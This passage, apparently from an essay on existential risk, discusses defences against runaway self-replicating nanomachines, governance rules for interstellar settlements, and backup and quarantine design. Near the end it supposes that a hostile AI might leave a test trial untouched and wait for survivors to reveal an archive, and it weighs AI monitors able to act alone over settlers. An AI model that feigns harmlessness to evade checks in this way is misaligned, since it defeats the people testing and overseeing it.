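Finally, Freitas recommended a long research programme to simulate attacks, learn to tell friendly machines from hostile ones and eventually design defences. He thought defenders would have an advantage because destroying a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Destroying replicators should also release less heat than they produce by copying themselves, so waste heat would not limit the defence.

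If a defender takes time t to find and destroy one replicator, and a replicator takes time τ to copy itself, the defenders can keep the outbreak from growing if their total mass is about

M(defenders) = (t / τ) × M(replicators).

With t at ten minutes and τ at one day, the defenders need 0.7% of the replicators' mass, or about 7 kilograms for a tonne of replicators. If they discover the outbreak ten days later, they need about 7 tonnes. The estimate is too low near the end of a clean-up, because t grows as the remaining replicators become harder to find.

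Freitas worked out a defence against airborne replicators. People would launch 88 kilograms of tiny robots, which could not copy themselves, from each of a million sites, about one per town. The robots would link together into a net around the whole Earth, with holes less than half a micrometre wide. The net would sink through the atmosphere in about 24 hours, catching the replicators on the way.

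By Freitas's own figures, the robots might not keep up. Once the replicators covered the sky, they could produce enough to cover it again about every 46 minutes, or 31 times a day, while the robots could carry only about 28 coverings a day. Freitas mentions a faster version that would filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes, but it would need 10,000 times as much net.

Any replicators that the net missed could restart the outbreak. Destroying all but one in a million would set it back by only about ten and a half hours. Freitas estimated that when sunlight had dimmed by 1%, there might already be about 10,000 replicators in each person's lungs, and more in birds and insects. A clean sky would therefore not show that the outbreak was over.

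Freitas and Merkle expect the emergency response to replicators to be as effective as firefighting, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft. The comparison is fair in that fire also spreads by itself. But fire is easy to see and needs fuel that is ready to burn, whereas replicators could hide, lie dormant or use a wider range of materials.

### What if the defence runs away?

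Defenders that copied themselves could make up for a late start, because their numbers would grow along with the outbreak. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an active shield that would serve as an immune system for the living world. Hughes calls such nanotechnological immune systems "blue goo".

A self-copying defence would bring back the danger it was meant to remove. Freitas's plan to inspect every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year needs 10^21 robots. If these robots copied themselves, and one copy in a billion lost its limit on copying, there would be about a trillion unlimited replicators. Freitas therefore preferred defenders that factories build in advance and that cannot reproduce, so a faulty one might do harm but would not multiply. However, the stockpile would be fixed, and a large enough outbreak could overwhelm it.

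Even defenders that can't copy themselves could attack the wrong target. Joy warned that nothing could prevent a shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. Later in 2000 he called Freitas's kind of defence so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

The harm from defensive robots attacking healthy cells by mistake would depend on whether they all made the same mistake. If they destroyed one healthy cell in a million at random each year, a tree would be unharmed. But if they all mistook wheat for a replicator, they could destroy the world's wheat in about a year. Requiring two differently designed robots to agree before either attacked would make such a mistake less likely, but it would also slow the defence while the replicators kept doubling.

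### Rules for many settlements

A defence that works on one planet may not help if people on another can start a disaster that destroys both. In the earlier model of settlement numbers, the danger grows with the number of independent authorities able to start such a disaster. Toby Ord has suggested that settlements could share a constitution, or be set up from the beginning so that they cannot cause a galaxy-wide disaster. A constitution that settlers take with them works without messages from home. But if someone discovers a new danger, an amendment could take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and distant settlements might make the same discovery before it arrives.

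Jordan Stone originally set six requirements for a government that could prevent such disasters:

- It must spread with the settlers or ahead of them.
- Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
- It must know every way to cause a galactic disaster or suffering on an astronomical scale.
- It must be able to observe any activity that might lead to one.
- It must have the power to stop that activity.
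- It must find emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of their government.

Stone observed that the requirements for knowledge, observation and power basically describe God, and admitted that the plan sounded authoritarian. He wanted people to delay interstellar travel until they had solved the problem. An early launch might be reversible, because a faster ship could overtake it. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take over 400 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and one that left 300 years later at ten times the speed would arrive about 80 years before it.

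The strongest objection is that people could not correct a government that nobody can overthrow. If it turned out to be cruel or mistaken, humanity could permanently lose its potential, which is itself an existential catastrophe. The requirements make this worse, because making the system better at stopping rebels also makes its errors harder to correct.

#### Limits on power, difference and numbers

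In 2026 Stone proposed several less demanding options. One is to limit each civilisation's resources to less than it would need to start a galactic disaster. This could work for disasters that need enormous energy, as strange matter or vacuum decay might, but not for self-copying machines, which can start small. Neighbours could also get around the limit by combining their resources. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else could prevent this, but it would have the power that the rule denies to everyone else, and it might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself. Civilisations could instead enforce the limit together, which would leave no single enforcer to corrupt, but a few that disagreed could break it.

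Another option is to keep all settlements alike by sending them updates from one centre. Stone accepts that the centre would be a single point of failure, and one bad update could reach every settlement.

People could also limit the number of independent actors. Machines might collect energy and materials from other stars where nobody lives, or people might live in virtual worlds and be unable to affect anything outside them. Both plans would still need machines at many stars, and if those machines copied themselves, each new copy would add some risk of a runaway. Virtual worlds also work only if digital minds are possible, which some philosophers deny. Staying at home would avoid the risk but give up almost everything that people might do elsewhere. Stone declined to choose among these options.

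#### Monitors that travel with settlers

One of Stone's critics expects people to solve the problem by sending AI monitors with travellers to enforce the law. Another reader proposed a less intrusive system that would look only for work on forbidden technologies, delete everything else it saw and alert others instead of acting itself. Stone asked whether help could arrive in time. If the nearest authority is five light-years away, help will arrive at least ten years after the alert is sent. To stop a disaster in progress, a monitor must therefore be able to act alone, which gives it considerable power over the settlers.

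Reliable monitors could greatly reduce the risk. With a million planets and Ord's one-in-a-million chance that each starts a disaster, the risk is 63% per century. If monitors stopped 99.9% of these disasters, the risk would fall to 0.1%. But if there were also a 1% chance per century that a shared fault disabled every monitor for the whole century, the total risk would be about 0.7%, mostly from the fault. Using several kinds of monitor would reduce this danger, but if each could act alone, people would have more systems to keep under control.

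### How should people design the backups?

Most of these rules would need many governments to implement them, but the owner of a single archive can improve its design. None of the measures below would stop vacuum decay.

| Measure | What it costs | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Offline or dormant copies | Older copies, and staff to maintain and test them | Threats already inside the copy; machines that consume the site |
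| Different designs | Higher prices, more training and harder repairs | Weaknesses that every design shares; machines that can use any of them as raw material |
| Staggered updates | More storage and some copies that are always old | Infections that stay hidden for longer than the whole cycle |
| One-way links | No way to confirm delivery or request missing data | Harmful content moving in the permitted direction |
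| Quarantine before reconnection | Delay when survivors may urgently need help | Threats that stay dormant for longer than the quarantine |
| Restoration only after the threat has gone | A long wait, perhaps a permanent one | A new release after restoration |

Keeping a backup drive offline most of the time protects it well against a fast attack. If a company connects the drive for one hour a week, an attack as fast as NotPetya has only about a 0.7% chance of catching it connected. But an infection that hides for a week will still be present the next time someone connects the drive. With two drives that are never online together, the company can check one for damage before exposing the other.

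Using several different designs can stop an outbreak if it lowers the reproduction number (R) below 1. For example, if a computer worm with R = 2 can infect only one of three equally common designs, two thirds of its contacts are with computers it can't infect, so R drops to 0.67 and the outbreak dies out. If R starts at 5, it drops only to 1.67, and the worm could infect about 68% of the vulnerable computers, or about 23% of all computers. If every computer had the same design, that worm would infect more than 99% of them.

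Diversity helps less with living things. A seed bank can store many varieties of wheat, and some may resist a new fungus, but all of them might be defenceless against mirror bacteria.

#### Updates and links

Staggering the updates makes a hidden infection less likely to reach every copy. If six sites are each updated every 60 days, all on the same day, an infection that has gone unnoticed for 25 days has a 42% chance of being in every copy. If one site is updated every ten days instead, at least three copies will always be older than that infection, and the newest of them will be no more than 35 days old. After an ordinary fire, there will still be a copy less than ten days old. An infection that stays hidden for more than 60 days would reach all six copies, so recovery would depend on the owners also having kept some much older ones.

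The protection a one-way link gives a backup site depends on its direction. A vault that can only receive data doesn't reveal its contents or condition, so an intruder can't watch the effect of an attack and adjust it. But a harmful program can still arrive with an ordinary update. A site that can only send data is protected from this and from an AI that travels as a signal. It can broadcast its archive to survivors, but nobody can update it over that link.

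The sender on a one-way link gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it has to send the data more than once. If each transmission of a file has an independent 1% chance of failing, sending the file three times reduces the chance of losing it to one in a million. Sending it three times also takes three times as long, which could matter on a link that people have deliberately kept slow.

#### Reconnecting and restoring

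A quarantine's length should depend on how long the threat can stay hidden, not on how long the visible disaster lasted. If an infection stays hidden for ten days on average, with the same chance of appearing each day, about 5% of infected arrivals still look healthy after 30 days and 0.25% after 60. After 60 days, a group of 100 infected arrivals still has a 22% chance of including at least one who looks healthy. Waiting is almost useless against a machine that can lie dormant for centuries, so the survivors would have to inspect or destroy everything that might carry one.

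Before restoring a whole site, survivors can test it with something expendable, such as a few plants or a computer with no link to the archive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the threat is still present and that, if present, it has a 90% chance of destroying the trial each year. If the trial survives, the chance that the threat remains falls to 9% after one year and 1% after two. This works for a pathogen or a simple machine, but a hostile AI might leave the trial alone and wait for the survivors to reveal the archive.

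Restoration can also use up the backup. If people plant the last seeds from a vault and the disease returns, they lose the crop for good. They should first multiply the seeds inside a sealed site and keep some in reserve, even though this delays the first harvest for people who may be short of food. Similarly, some survivors on a distant world would have to stay there while the others went home.
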